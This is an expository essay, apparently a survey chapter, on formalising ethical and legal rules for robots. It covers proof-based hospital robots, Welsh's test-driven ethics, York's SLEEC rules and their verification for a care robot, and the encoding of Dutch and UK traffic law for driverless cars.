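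To choose a code, the researchers have overseers suppose each one in turn and search for a proof that it leads to the best outcome. Here the search selects O*. But people also drew up the ranking of outcomes. An administrator who counted only lives and money would rank the result of J* highest, since it saves five people and avoids the cost of the drug, and the same search would then select J*. The researchers write that overseers will "hopefully" have required O*.

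Somebody also has to translate the code into formulas, and the proof applies only to the translation. In the 2006 manuscript, for example, the formula for J* makes R2 responsible for delaying the medication, but the English explanation below it names R1. The error is harmless there because the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. But a prover uses only the formula, so managers who had approved the English sentence would have approved a different rule from the one in the machine.

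### False facts and broken duties

The proof assumes that a particular device is a patient's life support, but on a real ward the robot would have to recognise this for itself. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that a robot can fail at this step even if its ethical reasoning is perfect. Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of drinks cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down somebody else's red tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody has told it that driving into a tower knocks it down.

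After the programmers fix that, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. When they fix that too, the operator claims the owner has given the tower away. A later version of the robot stops believing anyone who has given an improper order. This defeats the tricks, but it makes the robot useless to people who have forgotten which tower is which.

R1 could make a similar mistake. Suppose its code permits it to unplug equipment when a nurse needs a socket. It might have a proof that it must not end life support and still unplug the ventilator, if its facts did not include what the plug was for. Programmers can add more facts, but the robot then has more consequences to work through before it acts. The hospital proof also assumes that the robots do what they are strictly obliged to do, so it offers no protection against a faulty motor.

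Bringsjord and colleagues raised a further problem themselves. Their two conditions suit a ward where everybody keeps to the code, and people won't always do so. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly deontic logic can cope with this. In the hospital version of his puzzle:

1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
2. It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient beforehand.
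3. If Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient that the operation will happen.
4. Jones does not operate.

All four statements could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that Jones ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out such a pair of obligations, so the result is a contradiction.

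A contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because in ordinary logic anything follows from it. R1 could prove that every action is permitted, including the one its code most firmly forbids. Checking the rules for conflicts in advance might not catch the problem, since the first three statements are consistent until Jones fails to operate. The researchers answer that some deontic logics can handle broken duties, and that they were trying to adapt and automate these logics.

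### When no proof arrives

If the automated reasoning cannot settle what a robot should do, the robot must suspend its behaviour and consult people, who work through the question using an interactive program. That is sensible for R1, whose patient stays on life support in the meantime, but much less sensible for R2, because Code O* forbids R2 to delay the medication and waiting for an answer would delay it. The robots also work at night, when there may be few people to ask.

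The researchers argue that programs could already reason quickly enough over sets of about four million formulas, and that provers kept getting faster. However, they also expect real codes to need richer logics, which they would translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". No program can always determine whether a proof exists in first-order logic. A prover that has found nothing after a minute may be about to succeed or may search forever, so somebody has to decide how long the robot should wait.

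They concede that the method does not work if people cannot formulate a code. They recommend against putting robots into life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English. This is good advice, but "relieve severe pain promptly" is in clear English and still leaves a good deal to judgement.

### Tests for a reasonable robot

Welsh (2018), in *Ethics and Security Automata*, tackles the vagueness of rules with test-driven development, a method from the software industry in which programmers write the tests first and then write code until it passes them. Welsh starts with tests of specific norms and then builds up the knowledge a robot needs to pass them.

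To pass, a robot must act as a reasonable person would, a standard courts use to settle questions that statutes leave open. Such tests should show whether a robot follows the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. Suppose a ward's rule is to give each patient a sleeping tablet at ten o'clock. A robot that wakes a patient to hand over the tablet follows the letter of the rule, but any reasonable nurse would think that absurd.

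Welsh told Bartneck (2020) in the podcast interview *The Good Robot* that he would first make a robot obey the law of the place where it works. He thought this would cover a quarter or a third of its ethics without controversy. He also preferred to begin with cases that nobody disputes, for example that a robot should empty the bedpan of a sick man who cannot get to the toilet. Even then, the programmer has to represent who acts, who benefits and which results are good or bad for the patient.

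One of the harder cases Welsh discussed is almost the same as R1's. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. In Hospital, a surgeon can save five people by killing one for organs. A program that only counted lives would treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, Welsh suggested asking whether the people involved had freely accepted a risk, which a program can store as true or false. The surgeon's victim had not accepted any risk.

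Code O* forbids R1 to end the life support. A robot built Welsh's way would have a reason to refuse, and could apply it to cases nobody had listed. But the true-or-false question of whether someone accepted a risk also has an open texture. R1's patient may well have signed a form accepting the risks of her treatment. A reasonable person knows that she did not agree to give up her organs, but a program that recorded only "accepted risk: true" would put her in the same class as the people on the trolley tracks.

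Duties can also clash. In the doctoral thesis *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh (2019) settles these clashes outside the logic. The program ranks the available actions using rough estimates of utility and an order of priority among six kinds of interest: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. Like Arkin's governor, it uses a calculation when its rules do not settle the matter.

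Welsh told Bartneck that the code worked on about 70 test cases. Bringsjord and colleagues could fairly object that these successes don't prove the code will work on the next case. But a test can expose a bad code, which a proof that the robot obeys its code cannot do. For example, anyone who ran the Hospital case on a robot with code J would see the robot kill the patient.

The tests also have to come from somebody, and Welsh said that a robot with his program would contain "Sean Welsh's moral code". A higher court can correct a judge who misjudges what is reasonable, but a programmer's test can be appealed only if an institution provides a way to do so. The program also assumes a closed world, treating its description of a situation as complete, and Welsh did not claim that it could cope with an open one. He thought reproducing the reasonable person in a machine would be extraordinarily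 hard, and in 2020 he expected the whole project to take another 40 or 50 years.

### Proof-based ethics since 2006

Work on the logical approach continued. According to RPI's *teaching robots right from wrong*, the US Office of Naval Research funded a project on robots with moral competence, and the official in charge was Bello, one of the three authors from 2006. In 2019, Bringsjord and Giancola were teaching students that logic could protect people from powerful, autonomous and intelligent machines (*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*).

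Some of the original plan proved slow to carry out. The 2006 paper promised that proofs would come with explanations in ordinary English. Bringsjord's laboratory lists a conference paper from August 2022 titled "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs" (RAIR Lab, 2022), and the word "toward" suggests that the work was unfinished. There was also no consensus on which deontic logic is best, according to *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, who suspected that the answer depends on the application. They proposed software that lets researchers swap one logic for another and compare the results.

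Bringsjord and colleagues turned to formal logic partly because machines could not work directly with ordinary language, so nobody could give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to comply. That premise was out of date by 2026, because engineers could do something close to this with a robot controlled by a language model. A hospital that uses such a robot does not need to translate its code into formulas. But it loses the guarantee that the robot will follow the code, because a language model does not derive its actions from the code by steps that a theorem prover could check.

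Proof is still useful for the more modest job of checking that the norms are consistent. Furbach and colleagues point out that large sets of norms can contain contradictions that are hard to see, and that a theorem prover can look for them before any robot has to act.

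## A care robot with rules agreed by lawyers, carers and engineers

The hospital proofs start from an existing code, which a robot in a private home usually lacks. Data protection and safety law apply there, but no management has issued instructions on when to open the curtains or whether to call an ambulance for someone who doesn't want one. Researchers at the University of York, with partners at Toronto and other universities, have developed a method for writing such rules. They call them SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

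*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes SLEEC rules as specifying how a system should respond to particular circumstances that arise while it works. They do not give the robot its mission.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain the method with a robot that helps people dress at home. Stakeholders first list the principles that matter for the job, which can come from law, professional codes, religious custom and moral philosophy. From philosophy, Townsend and colleagues borrow W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which include justice and not harming others, and deliberately leave them unranked.

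A robot has no sensor for autonomy, so the group next looks for a proxy that the robot can detect or act on. The proxies for autonomy are the user's consent and instructions, which the robot can pick up through voice recognition. One proxy for privacy is whether outsiders can see the user undressed, which the robot can affect by closing the curtains.

The group then writes a preliminary rule, asks which principles it threatens, and adds defeaters. The preliminary curtain rule is to open the curtains whenever the user asks. This respects autonomy but might let the neighbours see the user undressed. The first defeater therefore has the robot keep the curtains closed if the user is undressed, and explain why. But the refusal might upset the user badly, so a second defeater has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The finished rule ranks privacy above an ordinary instruction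 and severe distress above privacy, but this ranking applies only to curtains.

Even this short rule is ambiguous. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated it into classical logic and first had to settle what "unless" means. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to forbid opening them for an undressed user. Troquard and colleagues argue that it only covers the user who is dressed, and that the rule must state separately what happens otherwise. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be an obligation to open the curtains, *n* an obligation not to, and *s* an obligation to explain. The rule is then

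$$(a \wedge d \to o) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge \neg h \to n \wedge s) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge h \to o)$$

In this formula the user is either dressed or not, and either highly distressed or not, but a real person can be half dressed and fairly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. That handles the vagueness better, but somebody still has to decide how much distress is enough for the robot to open the curtains.

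### ALMI's three rules

The York group's fullest example is ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prototype that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It uses a TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose its two jobs, which are helping the user cook a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire.

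The rules can mention only things that the robot can detect or do. A name with a capital letter, such as `MealTime`, stands for an event. A name that starts in lower case, such as `userOccupied`, stands for a measure, which is a fact the robot can look up when it needs to. Three of ALMI's rules look like this:

| Part of the rule | As written for the robot | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes` | Tell the user about a meal within ten minutes of the set time. |
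| R1, defeater | `unless userOccupied then RemindLater` | If the user is busy, give the reminder later. |
| R2 | `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes` | Call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. |
| R3 | `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | Call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. |
| R3, defeater | `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | If the person does not agree to the call, make no call for four minutes. |

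R3's defeater is there to protect autonomy, with assent as the proxy.

### A ban that outlasts a deadline

Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help. R3 forbids any emergency call until 12.04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12.01, R2 requires a call by 12.03, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

The timing of the alarm matters. If it sounds at 12.03, the deadline is 12.05, so the robot can wait for the ban to end at 12.04 and still call in time. Let the ban last *B* minutes, let R2 allow *D* minutes for the call, and let the alarm sound *a* minutes after the refusal. The rules conflict if the deadline arrives before the ban has ended:

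$$a + D \le B, \quad \text{so} \quad a \le B - D = 4 - 2 = 2$$

An alarm in the first two minutes of the ban therefore leaves the robot with no way to follow the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the ALMI rules with a ten-minute ban and a five-minute deadline, so an alarm in the first five minutes of that ban creates a conflict.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This makes *B* smaller than *D*, so a robot that hears the alarm during the ban can always wait for the ban to end and still call before the deadline.

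This fix is odd. Under the rules as written, the robot may still have to wait up to a minute in a burning house because its user refused an ambulance before the fire. The rules can also still conflict if the alarm sounds before the user refuses help. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before noon and the robot delays the call until 30 seconds after noon, as R2 allows. At noon the user falls and refuses help, which bans any call until 12.01. The robot would avoid this conflict by calling promptly, but R2 does not require it to.

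A defeater that lifted the ban during a fire would solve both problems. Calinescu and colleagues say that a smoke alarm should take priority over the ban when the robot is running, but they did not write this into R3.

### Someone who cannot say yes

R3 also treats anyone who has not agreed to a call as if they had refused one. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the defeater cancels the duty to call and forbids a call for four minutes. No rule obliges the robot to call afterwards, so it could leave an unconscious person on the floor without breaking any of its rules.

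The repair adds a measure called `userResponsive`. The start of R3 stays the same, and the new defeater, including the shorter ban, is

`unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`

If a user does not respond, the robot now makes an emergency call within four minutes. It needs a new capability to detect the lack of response. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a reply.

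The repaired rule protects a refusal for only one minute, down from an already short four. After that, none of the three rules forbids the robot from calling an ambulance that the user has just turned down. The defeater was meant to protect the user's autonomy, but resolving its clash with a fire rule has weakened it even when there is no fire. Someone who has slipped off the sofa and wants five minutes to get up unaided could reasonably object.

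Responsiveness is also an imperfect proxy for the capacity to refuse help. A user who has hit their head and mumbles "no" is responsive, so the robot respects the refusal. A deaf user who didn't hear the question may count as unresponsive, so the robot would call an ambulance for someone who is able to refuse it.

### Two ways to check a rule set

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) introduced York's own checker, SLEEC-TK. It translates the rules into a formal notation for processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then compares the rules in pairs. It finds pairs that a robot cannot always obey together, such as R2 and R3, and pairs in which one rule is redundant because obeying the other always means obeying it too.

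The second checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole rule set at once. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) explain how it turns each question about the rules into a search for a possible sequence of events. To check whether the rules are too restrictive, a user describes something the robot must be able to do, and the program searches for a sequence in which the robot does it without breaking any rule. If there is none, the rules are too restrictive.

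In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall. If the stakeholders want it to stay for at least 30 minutes, these rules make that impossible. The two rules do not conflict with each other, so checking pairs of rules for conflicts would not reveal the problem.

To test for gaps in the rules, someone describes an event that must never happen, and LEGOS-SLEEC searches for a sequence in which it happens even though the robot breaks no rule. The program also finds redundant rules and conflicts among several rules. The conflicts it reports are real, but it can miss some that arise only in particular situations.

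These tests depend on what people think to ask. Somebody has to tell the program that an unconscious person cannot assent, or that a robot should call for help for that person, and people tend to leave such things out because they seem obvious. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, therefore use language models to suggest the missing links between a robot's capabilities.

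### An emergency call that came too late

A robot can break its rules even when they are consistent, so the York method ends with formal verification, in which a computer exhaustively checks whether a model of the robot satisfies the rules.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI in which the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. The engineers describe the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and the verification tool compares it with the original R3 and finds a sequence that breaks the rule. It is mealtime and the user is free, so the robot tells the user and goes to fetch ingredients. The user falls. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before it has the user's assent and calls for help. R3 allows four minutes, so the engineers have to change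 the design.

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) applies the same framework to a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. The dressing robot also appears in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial on the whole method.

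In all this work the computer verifies a model of the software. Other tools can turn a verified RoboChart model into code, which removes one source of error. But the verification, like the hospital proofs, does not protect against perception errors, such as when the vision system misclassifies the user as a pile of laundry.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) say in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* that getting the rules to run on real robots has received less attention. Their solution is for robots that use ROS, a common software framework. Programmers write a default version of each behaviour and another version for every defeater. A monitoring program watches the robot's surroundings and switches between the versions as circumstances change.

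### Faults in 233 rules

The largest evaluation of the method comes from Feng and colleagues. It covers nine projects, among them ALMI, a dressing robot, a drone that protects forests and a system that keeps drivers attentive. Eight people wrote 233 rules for these projects, working in small teams, and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS-SLEEC then checked each project's rules in under a minute. The summary of the results gives 62 faults, but the counts for the separate projects add up to 68:

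| Type of fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Rules that conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Rules too restrictive for the robot's purpose | 2 |
| Gaps that permit something undesirable | 38 |

The program also reported six gaps that the rule-writers decided were not real problems. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 faults in 233 rules. Even on that count, there was about one fault for every six rules, after people had already reviewed the rules by hand.

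ALMI had 39 rules, with three conflicts and one gap. Such conflicts are easy to overlook because each of the 20 conflicts depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures that the robot could take, and a reviewer would have to imagine the right combination. But most of the faults were gaps, and the usual repair was to add a rule. This suggests that the rule-writers' main difficulty was thinking of everything the rules needed to cover, which is also where a checker helps least.

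The eight rule-writers were co-authors of the study, and they also judged which of the reported faults were real. Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people who built the checker, which helps, but outsiders might have found the checker harder to use. The study counted faults in the text of the rules but did not measure whether users were better off with a robot that followed the repaired version.

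Non-technical users struggle with some of the checkers' output. SLEEC-TK, for instance, reports a conflict as a string of events and tocks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain the output and suggest repairs. They gave two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to repair a set of four faulty rules. Working by hand, each group fixed two of the four. With the language model, both groups fixed all four, one in twelve and a half minutes and the other in the full 25.

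In this experiment, a rule set counted as finished once the checker found no more conflicts. This standard is easy to meet, since deleting ALMI's smoke alarm rule would also remove its conflict with R3. Someone who understands the purpose of the rules still has to judge the language model's suggestions.

### Who agrees the rules

Townsend and colleagues want a broad group to write the rules. It could include users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. They argue that the rules get their legitimacy from this consultation.

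The eight people who wrote rules for the published evaluation were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Four of them wrote ALMI's rules. None took part as a carer or an elderly user, although the Barcelona centre had given such people a say in what the robot would do. A carer used to helping people who have fallen might have asked about the unconscious user straight away.

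Who belongs to the group also affects the authority of its rules. A panel of experts does not have the authority in somebody's home that a hospital's management has on its wards. Some SLEEC rules, such as a rule to collect no more personal data than necessary, restate the law and bind the robot's makers anyway. The rest become organisational policy only when a care provider or manufacturer adopts them, and that organisation should then answer for them.

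In one exercise, researchers acting as robot developers surveyed 223 people in the United States about a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine. The respondents considered twelve ways a robot could respond, for eight illnesses that Annie might develop as a result of refusing, ranging from slightly blurred vision to acute schizophrenia. They agreed that the robot may repeat its request but must never hold Annie down and force the medicine on her. For the most serious illnesses, they also agreed that it may record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts.

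For about half of the combinations of illness and response, more than three-quarters of the respondents gave the same answer. They reached no consensus on the harder ones, such as how far a robot may restrict Annie's freedom when her illness is severe, perhaps by switching off her television or blocking a doorway. The survey therefore gave the developers some usable rules, but not for the cases where they most needed them. The respondents' median age was 34 and few of them worked in health care, so their views may differ from Annie's.

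### What to do when they disagree

Townsend and colleagues do not expect everyone to agree. They ask the group to decide which principle matters most in the context and to grade the harm a rule might do as high, moderate or low. For the curtain rule, the group judged that severe distress would do more harm than a loss of privacy. If members still disagree, the group should identify exactly where, and work out a policy for proceeding without agreement. Townsend and colleagues warn that more discussion can expose deeper disagreements, and that people may have to live with some of them. They also argue that a machine could not settle such a dispute, because the losing side would question the machine's legitimacy.

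This is realistic, but it doesn't determine who makes the final decision. A SLEEC group has no management to resolve disagreements, so the engineers might do so by default because they write the software. Calinescu and colleagues consider the problem unsolved and call for deliberation methods that would help stakeholders agree on an order of priority.

A user can also change their mind after the group has agreed the rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent setting limits it to partial tracking. Continuing would violate the patient's consent, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring their health. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the conflict, which would leave the system's controller stuck.

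### When to stop, and when to cancel

No group can list every defeater. Townsend and colleagues quote Alan Turing's view that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. They suggest that the group stop when another round would add nothing relevant or would not make anyone more confident in the rules. But a group may reach that point because it has run out of ideas. The 38 gaps LEGOS-SLEEC found were in rules that the people who wrote them had already reviewed and agreed. Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell when a rule set is sufficient, and want researchers to develop formal criteria for stopping.

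Calinescu and colleagues say developers should cancel the robot if the stakeholders cannot agree, if it would need a capability that nobody can build or afford, or if it is no longer useful once the engineers have removed its objectionable features. They regard cancellation as a positive outcome because it keeps a robot that might violate human norms out of people's homes and can show regulators where more work is needed.

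It is good that the method includes this option, but the people who would have to cancel the robot have often paid for it. Cancelling also has a downside for users. If ALMI's engineers cancelled the robot because they could not build a reliable test of whether someone is responsive, nobody would call for help when a user fell while alone. Even the faulty version of R3 would have brought help to anyone able to say yes.

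## Traffic law written as a program for driverless cars

Legislators have already written the traffic rules and courts settle disputes about what they mean, so designers of driverless cars do not need to convene a panel to agree on them. The rules also look easy to program because they are short and few of them depend on what a driver was thinking. Asaro took a relaxed view of driving on the assumption that these rules do not directly conflict.

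In a 2016 position paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, Henry Prakken warned that applying the law takes more than logic, because legislators cannot predict every circumstance and so write in general terms that somebody has to interpret. In 2017 he followed this with a study of Dutch traffic law, which consists mainly of the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and a more detailed set of regulations from 1990.

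### Obstacles in Dutch traffic law

Exceptions cause the least trouble. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, but another article lifts this duty in motorway traffic jams, and a police officer's instructions override both. A programmer can store the exceptions as defeaters. Let *D* mean that the car is driving on a public road, *J* that it is in a motorway jam, and *P* that an officer is directing it out of the right-hand lane. The duty is then

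$$D \wedge \neg J \wedge \neg P \to O(\text{keep right})$$

This works for exceptions that somebody has listed.

Dutch traffic rules also conflict, so Asaro's assumption does not hold there. One article forbids drivers to block a junction, and another obliges them to obey a police officer, who may order them to stop on one. But the regulations include rules for resolving such conflicts. An officer's instructions override signs, signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several speed limits applies. Courts can resolve conflicts that the legislators did not. For example, drivers who are turning or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary rules of priority. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way prevails. Before then, programmers would have had no authoritative answer.

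Open-textured rules are harder to program. A Dutch driver must stop at an amber light unless the car is so close that stopping is not "reasonably" possible. The Dutch Road Traffic Act also has a catch-all article that forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. California has a similar rule against driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic. Police there stopped a Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The California rule exempts slow driving that is necessary for safe operation, and Prakken points out that human drivers use experience and common sense to decide when slow is too slow.

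Rule changes are a smaller problem here than in tax or immigration law, because Dutch traffic legislation is fairly short and stable. But removing the driver changes what some rules mean. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) gives two British examples. The Highway Code tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey, but a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors. Drivers must also make sure that children's seat belts stay fastened. Without a driver, the car could be required to check the belts and stop if one is undone, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger, but legislators would have to choose because a programmer has no authority to do so.

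Some rules are clear but need common sense to apply. Dutch road users may not cut across a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. Either rule can be written in one line of a program, but the car still has to recognise a funeral procession or a person who moves with difficulty. It also needs local knowledge. A Dutch court once remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual at night in a city like Amsterdam, so a careful driver there has to expect people who are breaking the law.

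McLachlan and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by comparing rules for drivers with rules for manufacturers. The rules manufacturers must follow on brakes are precise and technical, and a programmer can translate them fairly directly. The rule that drivers must use those brakes with reasonable care and attention is vague because it has to cover situations nobody foresaw. A driverless car's software has to satisfy both kinds of rule.

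Prakken adds that obeying the law is not always the best behaviour. Joining a queue of cars that are all driving slightly above the speed limit, for example, is illegal but socially acceptable. Prakken therefore wants cars to be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one influence among several. This is sensible, but a manufacturer that lets its cars exceed the limit by 3 mph in such a queue has replaced the legislature's rule with its own organisational policy.

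### Three designs for a law-abiding car

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) summarises three designs that Prakken compared in the Dutch study. In the first, engineers build the car so that it cannot break the rules, and verify this before it goes on the road. Prakken thought this design had limited value for highly autonomous machines, because nobody can predict everything they will encounter.

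In the second design, the car stores the rules and uses logic to apply them as it drives. This method handles exceptions and priorities well, but it can't interpret a vague term or recognise an exception that nobody has written down. Governments have used such programs for years to process tax and benefit claims. Officials describe the facts of each claim in legal terms and can override a bad result, but a car in traffic has no official to do either.

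The third design trains the car on examples. A trained system usually cannot explain its decisions, so it could not serve as a judge. Prakken considered this less serious in a car, which only has to behave lawfully and can keep a log in case of a trial. But training does not guarantee lawful behaviour, so engineers have to test for it.

Prakken did not choose among the three designs. All three need a formal version of the law, either for the car to reason with or for engineers to check the car against. For the vague terms, Prakken suggested that government and industry agree on standards precise enough to program.

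Collenette and colleagues built a program of the second kind, called RoTRA, that advises a car but does not drive it. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and ended up with 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They left out rules that make no sense for a machine, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. One of the rules on fog lights looks like this:

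`rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [], [must-fog_lights_off])`

If the car reports clear visibility, RoTRA outputs that the car must turn off its fog lights. The car has to determine the visibility itself, although the Highway Code gives a guide figure of 100 metres.

In the Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice. Collenette and colleagues compared two simulated cars in a simple grid of roads. One followed all of RoTRA's advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts" and otherwise finished as fast as it could. Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

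Collenette and colleagues describe this as technically legal driving. That seems too generous, because under RoTRA cars must also show consideration for others and drive with care and attention. The second car broke these rules, but it had no way to work out what they meant. The first car had specific "should" rules, such as leaving room for oncoming traffic, that spelled this out.

### A safe distance in temporal logic

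Many traffic rules concern what happens over a period of time, so researchers write them in temporal logic. This adds operators to ordinary logic, such as **G** for "always" and **F** for "eventually". Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use it for a German rule on following distance. The distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be "large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. In simplified form, their version is

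$$\mathbf{G}(\text{another car is ahead} \to d > d_{\text{safe}})$$

Here *d* is the actual gap between the cars, and the program has to calculate the safe gap. Let *v* be the car's speed, *b* its hardest braking and *t* its reaction time, and let *v*′ and *b*′ be the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. Then

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v'^2}{2b'} + vt$$

The first term is the following car's braking distance, the second is the front car's, and the third is how far the following car travels before it reacts.

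The legislators required a distance that is "large enough", and Lin and colleagues chose the numbers that determine what is enough. They set the following car's braking at 6 m/s² and its reaction time at 0.4 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 33.3 − 25 + 8 = 16.3 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 28.3 metres.

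The word "generally" is also missing, because **G** means "always". The researchers left out a complication about cars that have just cut in, and a full version would need other exceptions too.

A second German rule forbids abrupt braking without reason. Lin and colleagues define a reason as the car carrying out its emergency plan, which brings it to a safe state. This definition justifies every emergency stop, whatever triggered it, but a court would want to know whether the car had needed to stop.

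In one system, a language model proposes driving actions in order of preference. A second program then calculates all the positions the car could reach if it took an action while obeying the rules and avoiding collisions. It rejects the action if no such positions are left at some point in the next few seconds. In one test, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, and its user had told it to drive faster. The model, GPT-4o, gave accelerating into the right-hand lane as its first suggestion and moving there at a steady speed as its second. The second program rejected both because the car could have hit the vehicle ahead.

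The model's third suggestion was to slow down and stay in lane. This avoided a collision but could not satisfy the traffic rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The rules conflicted, so the car fell back on its emergency plan and stopped.

Researchers began with the easier rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) mentions earlier work that covered speed and staying in lane but not overtaking or merging in turn. Rules with a time limit need a richer notation, since basic temporal logic can state that a car must eventually return to its lane but not that it must do so within five seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which can express such limits.

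### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, to specify what a car should do when it cannot obey every rule. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule gives a predicted path a score for how badly the path breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rule on a 45 km/h speed limit, for instance, might count the seconds the car spends above 45, so a car that has to speed does so for as short a time as possible.

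When the ranking is complete, the car compares two paths on the most important rule and moves down the list only if they tie. Let *r*₁ be the top rule, *r*₂ the next and so on. Path *x* is better than path *y* if

$$r_k(x) < r_k(y), \quad \text{where } k = \min\{i : r_i(x) \neq r_i(y)\}$$

One of their examples involves a stopped vehicle blocking the lane. Suppose that the lane's edge is a solid line, which the law forbids drivers to cross. The car has four possible paths, and a 1 means that the path breaks the rule:

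| Path | Remains blocked | Crosses the line | Passes or stops too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line slightly | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross the line by more | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against staying blocked ranks highest and the preference for short paths ranks lowest. If keeping to the lane outranks keeping clear of the vehicle, the car takes path B. Under the reverse ranking, C and D are both better than B, and the car takes C because it is the shorter of the two. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in the planning software of a test car, and the car chose its paths accordingly. The researchers can also leave the two middle rules unranked and let each manufacturer decide their order.

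The top rule in this example does not come from traffic law. A car may wait behind a stopped vehicle, at least until it starts to hold up other traffic, but this ranking puts getting past the vehicle above not crossing the solid line. Many human drivers would agree with that order if the other lane were empty.

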